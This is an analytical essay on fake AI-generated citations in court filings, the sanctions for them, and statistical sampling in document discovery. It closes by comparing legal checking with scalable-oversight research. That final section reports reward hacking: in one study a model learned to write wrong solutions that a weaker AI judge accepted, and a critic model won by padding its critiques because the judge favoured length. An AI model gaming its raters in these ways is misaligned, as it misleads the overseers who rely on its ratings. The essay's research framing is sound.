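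The June ruling spared the two lawyers contempt proceedings but put more responsibility on their superiors. According to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), law firm partners and the heads of barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI, and can expect courts to ask about those measures in future cases. This gives firms a reason to build a review system, while a signature rule mainly gives the signer a reason to be careful. The Delaware judge in *Leiske* later used similar reasoning when she spared a firm sanctions because of its policy and training.

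### What judges impose

In one of the milder responses, an appeals panel only told a creditor's lawyer to "exercise care and diligence". Judge Hamilton dissented and wanted sanctions like those the same court had imposed in other recent cases, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. In *Mata*, the court imposed a fine and also ordered letters to the client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute removed a California lawyer from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's costs.

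A party can also lose the motion. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025) describes a judge who threw out a motion because the lawyer had misstated the content of at least six cited cases. "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature," the judge told him. The heaviest penalty for a party is dismissal of the whole case. In June 2023, eight days before the *Mata* order, a court in Maine dismissed the case of a person without a lawyer who had cited two invented cases, and ordered that person to pay the other side's fees and costs.

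Fines have not clearly grown. The *Mata* lawyers and their firm shared a $5,000 fine in 2023, and the lawyer in *Leiske* paid $2,500 in November 2026. The conduct varies too much for a handful of cases to establish a trend, although the two-year bans and suspensions of 2026 are far harsher than the sanctions in *Mata*.

Fines of this size are probably too small to make a full check worthwhile on their own. For the brief used in earlier examples, with 40 citations and a 3% fault rate, a full check costs about $2,000 (400 minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour) and cuts the chance of filing at least one bad citation from 70% to 11%. If courts notice and punish 5% of briefs with a bad citation, which is a guess, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000/(0.59 × 0.05), or about $68,000, for the check to pay for itself.

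If courts caught half of such briefs, a penalty of about $6,800 would be enough. Lawyers also risk their reputation, their clients and sometimes their licence, so the real deterrent is larger than the fine. Still, on this calculation, courts might gain as much from catching more errors as from punishing them more heavily. They could, for example, look up every cited case automatically and have a clerk check any that the search fails to find.

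### The growth of the Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the main public count in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. His count, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which someone alleged AI use but it was not confirmed. He leaves out mere allegations of hallucination and notes that the total number of fake citations is necessarily larger.

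beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes an early total of 121. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gives 129, more than 30 of them added in May 2025. Its headline blames lawyers for all of these, but the database also covers people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 that December, about 90% of them from 2025. The latest total, 2,334, comes from Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

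| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | about 120–130 | – |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | about 3 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The total is still rising, but the number of new cases per quarter has started to fall. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and says of the whole collection, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He has built a commercial-style citation checker and offers demonstrations of it, so he has little to gain from playing down the problem.

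The recent fall is probably smaller than it looks, because cases enter the database late. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026 if those figures cover the whole database. Only 712 were listed at the end of December 2025, so about a quarter of the older cases were added after that date. The counts for the latest quarters will presumably grow in the same way.

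A change in the type of error could also reduce the count. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. These errors take longer to find than an invented case. As for better models, Liu and colleagues found that the free ChatGPT model of November 2025 produced more false citations than its mid-2024 predecessor, though newer models may have improved since. Fear of sanctions may also have helped, but the quarterly figures can't separate its effect from the other explanations.

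### Why the earlier growth does not settle the question

It is tempting to read the jump from about 120 cases to more than 2,000 as proof that sanctions do not deter. The number of recorded decisions is roughly the product of three quantities:

recorded decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with an uncaught fake × share of those that end in a recorded decision.

Deterrence mainly lowers the second quantity. Suppose that in one year people file 10,000 AI-assisted papers, 5% contain a fake, and a tenth of those lead to a recorded decision. That gives 50 decisions. The next year there are 40,000 such papers, lawyers are twice as careful, so only 2.5% contain a fake, and courts and researchers pick up a fifth of them. The count rises to 200 even though the rate of fakes has halved. (All these figures are invented.)

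Use of AI certainly rose. Williams cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI went from 14% to 26% in a year. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites another in which 96% of summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% the summer before. Detection presumably rose too, since judges and opposing lawyers have now heard of *Mata*.

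Reporting also improved. Charlotin relies on referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags cases, and a well-known database attracts more referrals. He says his coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to get. Lexis plans to label fictitious citations, according to the UNC Law Library, and the labels should make decisions about them easier to find.

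Better reporting could fix part of this. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make courts report every AI-related sanction to the federal courts' administrative office. That would produce a reliable count of sanctions, but the number of AI-assisted filings would remain unknown. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to check the citations in random samples of filings from before and after a rule change. Florida's rule took effect on a single day, which makes the comparison fairly simple. In New York, researchers could compare courts that adopted the model rule with courts that did not, though the adopters may be those with the worst problems.

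### Who appears in the cases

Most of the cases do not involve lawyers. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's American cases in October 2025 and found 160 in which the party had no lawyer and 114 involving a lawyer's filing. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) classifies 64 of 100 entries as self-represented, 18 as lawyers' cases and 18 as mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that the figures do not show which group makes more errors.

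Much of the system for deterring misconduct works through the licence to practise. A bar association can't suspend non-lawyers who represent themselves, and they are unlikely to read ethics opinions. Judges are also often more lenient with them. When an Australian appellant without a lawyer cited fictitious authorities in 2023, the court dismissed the appeal for lack of merit and imposed no fine. Pfefferkorn concludes that no number of courses or ethics opinions will fix this part of the problem. Because the total number of cases includes these litigants, it is a poor measure of whether professional discipline deters lawyers.

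Pfefferkorn's analysis of the 114 lawyers' cases, which run from June 2023 to October 2025, counted 129 firms and public bodies.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26–1,000 lawyers | 9 | 7% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 2% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

Small firms have fewer people to check a draft and, according to the surveys described earlier, are less likely to have an AI policy. Pfefferkorn also points to their heavy caseloads and limited support. But the American profession consists largely of small practices, so they would make up much of the list even if every firm were equally careful. Working out their relative risk would require knowing what share of all AI-assisted filings comes from small firms. Large firms may also catch more of their errors before filing, or settle matters before a judge writes about them.

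The same caution applies to counts of the tools involved. A tool was identified in only 34 of the cases, and ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those. That share may reflect how widely ChatGPT is used, since 63% of the Texas lawyers who use AI use it. Westlaw's tools appeared in six cases and Lexis's in three, so paying for a legal product did not prevent the problem. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) likewise found that chatbots were the usual source for both lawyers and self-represented parties.

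Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcies and family disputes, which do not divide neatly into two sides.

Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one with four cases in 30 days. Those four cases are weak evidence against deterrence, because the lawyer may have filed the papers before the first sanction. The case of the Mississippi lawyer who apologised in January 2026 and cited more fake authorities in March is stronger evidence, because she already knew that a judge was considering sanctions. Warnings may still have deterred many other lawyers, since these few cases reveal little about how others responded.

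### Williams's objection: process in place of evidence

Lawyers also need to know how to meet a duty to check. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court and the University at Buffalo, examined the state's rules, ethics guidance and training materials on AI. He argues that together they require knowledge nobody has. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to match the amount of checking to the tool and the task, and to do that they need to know how often the tool fails at that task and how easily a reader would notice the errors.

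In New York, legal educators tell lawyers to find out whether a tool has "a known error rate", and a guide for legal aid organisations lists error rates among the measures of success they should use. Yet the state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

According to Williams, institutions use procedure to make up for the lack of settled results. A policy requires lawyers to verify the output but doesn't specify how much verification is enough. A private pilot test covers a handful of documents, leaves no record that other firms can use, and goes out of date when the vendor changes the model. Opinion 512 suggests asking specialists, but they have no settled results to consult either.

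The court system approves AI tools for its own staff, but approval means only that a product is technically safe, not that it suits any particular task. Training courses mostly recommend more review and more policies. Certification records that a lawyer has taken responsibility for the paper but does not show that the review worked.

Much of this argument is right. A legal aid office with a few lawyers can't run a proper test of a language model, and if hundreds of offices ran small, different tests, nobody could combine the results. The argument is strongest for errors that take a long time to check for, such as a subtle misreading of a precedent or an omission from the summary of a 500-page record. A lawyer who knew where a tool usually fails could use the hours available for checking these much better.

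The argument that lawyers need error rates to decide how much to verify is weaker for fabricated citations, because looking up every case takes so little time. Williams accepts that citation checking is a defined task with adequate software. He uses *Withers* as an example of a policy that told a lawyer to verify without saying how much. But the lawyer in that case had not verified the tool's results at all, and no published error rate would have justified that.

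Defenders of personal liability can accept that the evidence is missing, because a court that holds the lawyer liable for errors does not need to know how often the tool makes them. The lawyer chose the tool, knows the task, and can decide whether to test it, check everything or work without it. Above the Law similarly argues that practitioners, not the technology, are at fault for fake cases in filings. Liability also needs no new rule when a vendor releases a new model.

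The threat of sanctions works best where a court can easily confirm the error. Lawyers who fear sanctions will look up every case to check that it exists, which takes little effort. They have less reason to reread a real precedent to check that they described it correctly, because judges seldom sanction lawyers for misdescribing one. Lawyers also learn slowly from liability, because they hear about an error only if somebody else finds it, and they may file unchecked briefs for years without learning how many were wrong.

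Personal liability for lawyers also leaves out the vendor, which is best placed to measure a tool's error rate. A vendor can run thousands of test questions on each new version, while a lawyer sees only a few answers on a few matters. Restrepo and colleagues note that courts have not yet settled whether makers of legal research software are liable for its failures. In another field, a New York trial court has allowed product-liability claims against ByteDance over the design of an algorithm to go forward. For now, the lawyer bears most of the consequences of a bad citation. Lawyers can most directly shift some of that burden to vendors by refusing to buy a tool without measured error rates for the tasks it will do.

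## Measuring review by sampling: the example of document discovery

Williams points out that error rates have been measured for one kind of legal work, document discovery. In discovery, a stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side must hand over the documents the other has requested. A request might cover every email about a company's financial forecasts, and the lawyers may have to find those emails among millions.

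Lawyers used to read every document in the collection. According to Bauer (2018), courts assumed that this review was accurate and deferred to the attorney's judgment unless the other side could show a deficiency. In technology-assisted review, trained software sorts the documents so that people read only some of them. As this method spread, Bauer writes, statistical checks on the quality of the result received more emphasis.

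### From labelled examples to a discarded pile

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012), apparently the first court opinion to approve the method, describes the steps in detail. Five women had sued an advertising group for sex discrimination, and the defendant had about three million emails to search.

1. Senior lawyers label examples as relevant or irrelevant. The defendant's lawyers began with a random sample of 2,399 emails and added results from keyword searches, including about 4,000 emails found with the plaintiffs' keywords.
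2. The software learns what distinguishes the two groups and gives every email a score, from 100 for the most likely to be relevant down to 0.
3. The lawyers label at least 500 more emails, and the software adjusts its scores. The plan allowed for seven such rounds, or more if the results had not settled.
4. The lawyers choose a cutoff. They review the emails above it for handing over and discard the rest.
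5. They read a random sample of the discarded emails, again 2,399, and count the relevant ones.

The last step is called an elusion test because it estimates how many relevant documents eluded the search. In a newer version of the method, continuous active learning, the software keeps learning as reviewers work and always shows them the remaining documents most likely to be relevant. They stop when relevant documents become rare.

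### What a sample of the discards shows

Suppose the lawyers have found 40,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000. They read 2,400 of the discards and find 12 relevant ones. (These figures are illustrative.)

- Elusion rate = relevant documents in the sample ÷ sample size = 12/2,400 = 0.5%.
- Missed documents = elusion rate × discarded documents = 0.005 × 900,000 = 4,500.
- Recall = found ÷ (found + missed) = 40,000/44,500, or about 90%.

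Another random sample might have contained 8 relevant documents or 17. An exact 95% confidence interval for 12 in 2,400 runs from 0.26% to 0.87%, or about 2,300 to 7,800 missed documents. Recall therefore lies between 84% and 94%. Halving the width of that range would take a sample about four times as large.

The figure of 2,399 comes from a standard formula for sample size, n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m², where m is the margin of error and p is the share of relevant documents. The parties set m at two percentage points and had to assume p was 50% because that value requires the largest sample. The formula gives 2,401, and a small correction for a collection of three million documents reduces it to 2,399.

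A margin of two percentage points on the share of relevant documents in the discard pile can still leave recall very uncertain. Two percent of 900,000 is 18,000 documents, four times the estimated number missed. The actual margin in the example is much narrower, but only because relevant documents are so rare among the discards.

A sample with no relevant documents does not prove that the pile has none. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n documents and finding none that are relevant is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A sample of 2,400 with no relevant documents rules out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 0.125%, or 1,125 missed documents in 900,000.

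Recall also depends on how many relevant documents the lawyers found. If they found 40,000, recall is at least 97%. If they found only 1,000, it could be as low as 47%. The elusion test looks perfect in both cases, so a low elusion rate is nearly meaningless without the other counts.

### How often experts disagree about relevance

The arithmetic also holds only if the person reading the sample can tell which documents are relevant. Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, which is the number of documents both call relevant divided by the number at least one calls relevant.

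*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) collected the early results. Ellen Voorhees compared three professional search experts on non-legal topics and found an overlap of 42% to 49% between any two of them. Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two professional teams review 5,000 documents from the Justice Department's inquiry into the merger of Verizon and MCI. The two teams' overlap was 28%, and each team's overlap with the original review was only 16%.

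Overlap is lower than plain agreement because it leaves out the documents that both teams called irrelevant. Those two teams gave the same label to about 70% of the documents, but for most of these the label was "irrelevant".

Even one person is not fully consistent. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, cite their earlier work with a state archivist who judged the same records twice. His two sets of judgments overlapped by 60% to 81%, depending on the question.

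Reviewers are also poor at estimating how much they have missed. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, searchers used keywords to look for documents about a legal matter and stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%.

### Assisted review against reading everything

Grossman and Cormack's own comparison used 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In a 2009 exercise run by a US government standards institute, teams searched this collection in response to mock requests. Law students or professional reviewers separately labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. If a team disputed a label, a senior lawyer decided.

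| Request | Assisted: recall / precision | Manual: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 77.8% / 91.2% | 75.6% / 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67.3% / 88.4% | 79.9% / 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% / 69.2% | 25.2% / 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% / 84.4% | 36.9% / 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% / 90.7% | 79.0% / 89.0% |
| **Average** | **76.7% / 84.7%** | **59.3% / 31.7%** |

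The advantage in precision is statistically significant, but the average advantage in recall is not. The assisted teams read, on average, only 1.9% of the collection.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed. They judged 65% of the misses to be plain mistakes. In one case, a reviewer had marked an email irrelevant to the request about destroying documents, although its author planned to be "shredding" until 11am. They attributed another 31% to misreading the guidelines and considered only 4% debatable.

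The comparison has some weaknesses. Cormack worked on four of the five assisted searches, and he and Grossman picked the two teams, out of eleven, that seemed most likely to beat manual review. They also classified the missed documents themselves. Their study undermined the assumption that reading everything is the safest method by showing that good assisted review can beat ordinary manual review, but it does not show that every product sold as assisted review will do as well.

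### How courts came to accept it

Peck relied on that study when he approved the method in February 2012. The plaintiffs had agreed to it in principle but disputed the details. The defendant wanted to review and hand over only the top 40,000 emails, at a cost of about $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody could know what the cutoff would exclude until the software had been trained and tested.

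The plaintiffs also objected that the protocol set no limit on how many relevant emails the final sample could contain. Peck declined to set one in advance, reasoning that a single highly relevant email among the discards might require retraining the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter. He noted that no lawyer could honestly certify that a search of three million emails was complete, and that the rules of discovery do not require such a certification. He also gave weight to the defendant's promise to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document used to train and test the software, including the irrelevant ones.

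The district judge upheld his rulings that April, according to Butler Snow's *2012 A Document Review Odyssey* (2012). The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, 2nd Edition* (2023) describes how later disputes shifted to methods, metrics and validation. Courts still avoid setting a universal minimum score. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a 2024 order in litigation against Uber that required the parties to disclose recall but set no minimum.

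### Language models on the same task

A language model can sort documents without labelled examples. Senior lawyers already write a protocol for human reviewers that defines what counts as relevant, and *Beyond the Bar*, an early study of GPT-4 in a live case, describes using a similar protocol as the model's prompt.

The law firm Redgrave published a larger test in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that one lawyer spent 18 hours on a review with Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, while 24 people spent 1,123 hours on a review with Relativity's older active-learning software. A subject expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

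Against the expert's labels, the AI tool had 88% recall (95% confidence interval 78% to 94%) and 29% precision. The human team had 64% recall (52% to 75%) and 39% precision. Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and object that the two processes did different jobs. In one, human reviewers could reject what the software had picked. In the other, the tool's choices were final. They calculated recall for both arrangements:

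| Who makes the final decision | Active learning | Generative AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software | 97% | 88% |

The model's large lead disappears on this comparison. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the active-learning software had shown the reviewers about three-quarters of the collection. But an older type of algorithm trained on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' labels roughly matched the AI tool. Cormack and Grossman developed that algorithm, so they have a stake in the result, though the confidence intervals support their caution about declaring a winner.

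The table also shows that the failure was in the human review. The software passed about 71 of the expert's 73 relevant documents to the reviewers, who rejected about 24 of them. Yet the team's own check of the discards reported 100% recall. As Cameron explains, a document that a reviewer wrongly marks irrelevant drops out of the production and becomes training data, and the standard check doesn't cover it. An elusion test samples only the software's discards, so it can't measure the reviewers' later errors, which came to light only when someone else read a sample from the whole collection.

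The expert was fallible too. When Redgrave showed him the AI tool's reasoning for 151 documents he had marked irrelevant, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron points out that nobody ran the test in the other direction or asked another expert to judge whether the reasoning was correct or only persuasive.

These results come from a single, much-publicised dispute. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) reported that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents to produce.

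### Why Williams thinks the method does not transfer

Williams argues that discovery has three convenient properties: a fixed set of documents to classify, an affordable way to establish the right answer for a sample, and a legal standard expressed as a rate. He thinks generated drafts lack all three.

He objects that checking some drafts takes as much work as writing them, which is true of a memo that may omit a controlling case. But with sampling, a firm that can't repeat the research for every memo might still manage it for 30 a year. The right answers in discovery are also less certain than his contrast implies, since experts often disagree about them.

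Williams also argues that statistics from repeated trials do not apply to generated documents because each one is unique. But the emails in a discovery collection are all different too, and they can still be sampled. Random sampling requires a defined population and a question that a reader can ask about every item in it. All citations in the briefs a firm filed in 2026 would meet that requirement. Williams is right, though, that the resulting rate cannot show that an individual draft is sound.

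His strongest objection is that a court may accept a search that misses 5% of the relevant emails, but not a brief in which 5% of the cases are invented. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to clear a brief for filing. If one of its 40 citations is fake, a partner who checks ten at random has only a 25% chance of finding it. Discovery isn't entirely different, since Peck recognised that one crucial email could matter more than the percentage missed. But where a court will not tolerate even one error, someone has to check every item, and sampling can only measure how well they did it.

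### What a law firm could still sample

Citations are the easiest place to start because a cite-checker sorts them much as discovery software sorts emails. The citations it approves correspond to the emails the software discards.

In a hypothetical example, a firm's drafts contain 8,000 citations in a year, or 40 in each of 200 briefs. Its checkers find and correct 200 faulty citations and approve the other 7,800. Another lawyer rechecks a random 600 of the approved citations and finds three faults. That rate of 0.5% implies 39 missed faults in total, so the checkers caught 200 of an estimated 239, or 84%. The confidence interval is wide, from 64% to 96%, and at ten minutes per citation the audit takes 100 hours. Still, the firm would have an estimate of its catch rate, which almost no firm has now. It would have to log every correction its checkers make, and the Redgrave result shows why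 a different person should do the rechecking.

Sampling is much weaker as proof that nearly all briefs are clean. If the lawyer rechecks 300 approved citations and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a third of briefs with 40 citations would contain at least one fault, if faults are independent. To show that fewer than 1% of briefs contain a fault, the lawyer would need a clean sample of about 12,000 citations, more than the firm filed all year.

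Reviewers also agree more on some types of fault than on others. Two people will agree on whether a case exists, but they are less likely to agree on whether it supports the brief's claim. Legal analysts disagreed with some of Verma's labels on that question. If a firm's reviewers disagreed that often, a measured misrepresentation rate of 0.5% would mean little.

Clause extraction is even closer to discovery. Suppose a company wants to know which of its 5,000 supply contracts let the supplier cancel after a takeover, and software finds the clause in 400. If a lawyer reads 300 of the other 4,600 and finds no such clause, the software has probably missed no more than 46, which means it caught at least about 90%. Sampling can measure omissions here only because the company decided beforehand which clause to look for.

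A firm could check the clauses that contract review software labels "Acceptable" in a similar way, by having someone read a random sample of them each month to estimate how many do not match the playbook.

To check briefs for omissions and weak arguments, the firm has to sample whole filings and have a lawyer repeat the research. Whole filings are also the better unit to sample if faults cluster, because the firm learns less from 600 citations in a few careless briefs than from 600 spread across many. Repeating the research for 30 filings, at six hours each, would take 180 hours. If the sample contained no serious omissions, the firm could conclude only that no more than about 10% of the year's filings had one. The firm might learn more from any omissions it did find, since reviewers would know where to look if several were of the same kind.

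## Legal checking compared with methods for overseeing AI at scale

Sampling can measure a reviewer's work only if someone can tell which of the sampled items are wrong. Researchers who study advanced AI have to plan for work that is too long or too difficult for anyone to judge unaided. They call this the scalable oversight problem.

Overlooking the same kind of mistake repeatedly is most serious during training. Developers often have people, or another model, rate a model's answers, and then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters regularly overlook one kind of mistake, training can teach the model to make it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned during training to write wrong mathematical solutions that a weaker AI judge accepted, so its ratings rose while its accuracy fell. Researchers call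 this reward hacking. The problem is milder when a law partner overlooks the same mistake every week, because the associate is not retrained thousands of times on the partner's approval.

Three of the proposed remedies resemble things lawyers already do. A supervisor can split a task into parts that are easier to check, have one model criticise another's output, or have two models argue before a judge.

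### Task decomposition and the checklist

Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed a version of task decomposition for AI oversight in 2018. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a recent one on people they had recruited online:

1. A model, GPT-5-mini, splits a question into subtasks, nearly nine on average.
2. It answers each subtask and states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.
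3. A person answers the subtasks where the model's confidence is below 0.8, about a fifth of them.
4. The model combines all the answers into a final one.

The researchers used 191 questions on which the model was least confident. On questions about long texts, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than when people worked unaided, and on factual questions that needed a search, it was 10 points higher. People answered only 0.5% of the subtasks about long texts, though, so the 25-point gain probably came mostly from the model. Accuracy was 41.7 points lower on graduate-level science questions, but only about 15 of the 191 were of this type.

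The method made no difference when the task was to detect deception. For example, given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

The checklist in the default-judgment trial avoids this failure because its questions come from California law, which fixes in advance what the file must contain. Combining the answers is easy because a claim that fails one requirement fails as a whole. The students could also consult the whole file. In Xu and colleagues' test, the model under supervision wrote the list, and the person checking it was unlikely to notice a question that the model had left out. A lawyer reviewing a model's memo can make the check somewhat more independent of the model by listing the points the memo should cover before reading it.

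Errors accumulate even with a good checklist. The students with an AI assistant judged about 94% of individual requirements correctly. If their errors were independent, they would get all seven right in about 65% of files (0.94^7).

Some parts of a divided task also remain hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much weight an experiment deserves, on which experts may disagree. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. A lawyer checking a citation can split off simple questions, such as whether the case exists and whether the quotation matches, but whether the case supports the argument is harder to judge.

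*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing supervision among several experts when no single expert can judge the whole task. It shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy when experts can only rule out an answer. Law firms do something similar when tax and employment lawyers each review their own part of a deal, although someone still has to check that the parts fit together.

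### Model critics and the cite-checker

A critic model lists the faults in another model's answer, and the supervisor reads both the answer and the critique before deciding. Assessing a specific objection is often easier than finding the fault unaided.

Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25, so each could gain only if the other lost. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct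 answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the fact that the judge favoured long text. In early runs its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every exchange as a result. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault.

A human cite-checker gains nothing by persuading the partner that a good citation is bad, so the firm doesn't need a word limit to keep the checker honest. The checker is also a different person from the drafter and works from the published decisions. Kenton and colleagues' critic shared all its parameters with the solver, so a misconception about mathematics would probably have affected both. The critic saw only the problem and the solution, which is usually enough in mathematics, but a critic of a legal brief also needs the cited cases, as the automatic citation checkers described earlier do.

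The closest test of model criticism with human supervisors had less encouraging results. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that most but not all of the answers were right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer.

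Participants with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so after roughly 1,700 hours of research, both groups did slightly worse than if they had accepted every answer. Experts judged that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one suggestion on its list would probably have led a non-expert towards the right answer. But participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. A modern critic might do better, because GPT-4 is an old model and a list of things to check is a weaker aid than a stated objection.

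Supervisors must also act on the errors they notice, just as a cite-checker's doubts are useful only if someone changes the brief. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. However, they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

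### Debate and the adversarial hearing

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers over several rounds, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. The method relies on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

Short debates did not help human judges in 2022, but in 2023 debate beat advice from a single expert when only the debaters could read the full source text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test with human judges. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. For some participants, two copies of Claude Opus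 4.5 debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

| What the participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it in a group | 52.0% | 62.2% |
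| Read a debate, then took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then took a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from reading a debate alone and from both kinds of vote, which Carro and colleagues calculated afterwards from individual answers, are statistically significant. Group discussion added nothing to the gain from the debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 and found that people's accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after advice from a single AI. Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but it did not make people reliable judges. The paper's percentages imply that 92 people read a debate alone, and that 38 of them were right before it and 53 after. People guessing at random would get at least 53 of 92 right about 9% of the time. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy,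 since participants who ended up at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues tried a simpler version in an earlier experiment, with 192 people and an older GPT model that was right on three questions out of four. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did better than the others when the model was wrong.

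In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model had initially chosen the wrong one. They usually did so by finding a contradiction in its answers or by asking about the same point in different ways. Lawyers use the same techniques in cross-examination, but the techniques work poorly when a witness or a model gives a consistent false account.

Presenting evidence for each option may help even without a full debate. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI's advice was wrong, an "evaluative" assistant, which sets out the evidence for and against the options, multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 11 compared with conventional explanations. For example, if 20% of people would have chosen correctly with conventional explanations, about 73% would do so with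 the evaluative assistant. The estimate of 11 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 28. Wrong provisions that almost applied were much harder to catch than clearly irrelevant ones.

An adversarial hearing is a useful check because the lawyers work for different clients and do their own research, and the judge can look up any authority that either side cites. A lawyer who makes a false statement also risks sanctions, even after winning.

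AI debate reproduces the opposed interests found in legal checking but little else. Carro and colleagues' debaters were copies of one model, so they probably shared its false beliefs. In the 2023 experiment, the judge saw only the short passages of the source that the debaters chose to quote. Models also have no professional licence that they could lose for lying. The closest substitute is the reward a model earns in training, but that depends on convincing the judge, so the debater isn't penalised for a lie that the judge misses. A court can still punish a lawyer for a false citation discovered a year later.

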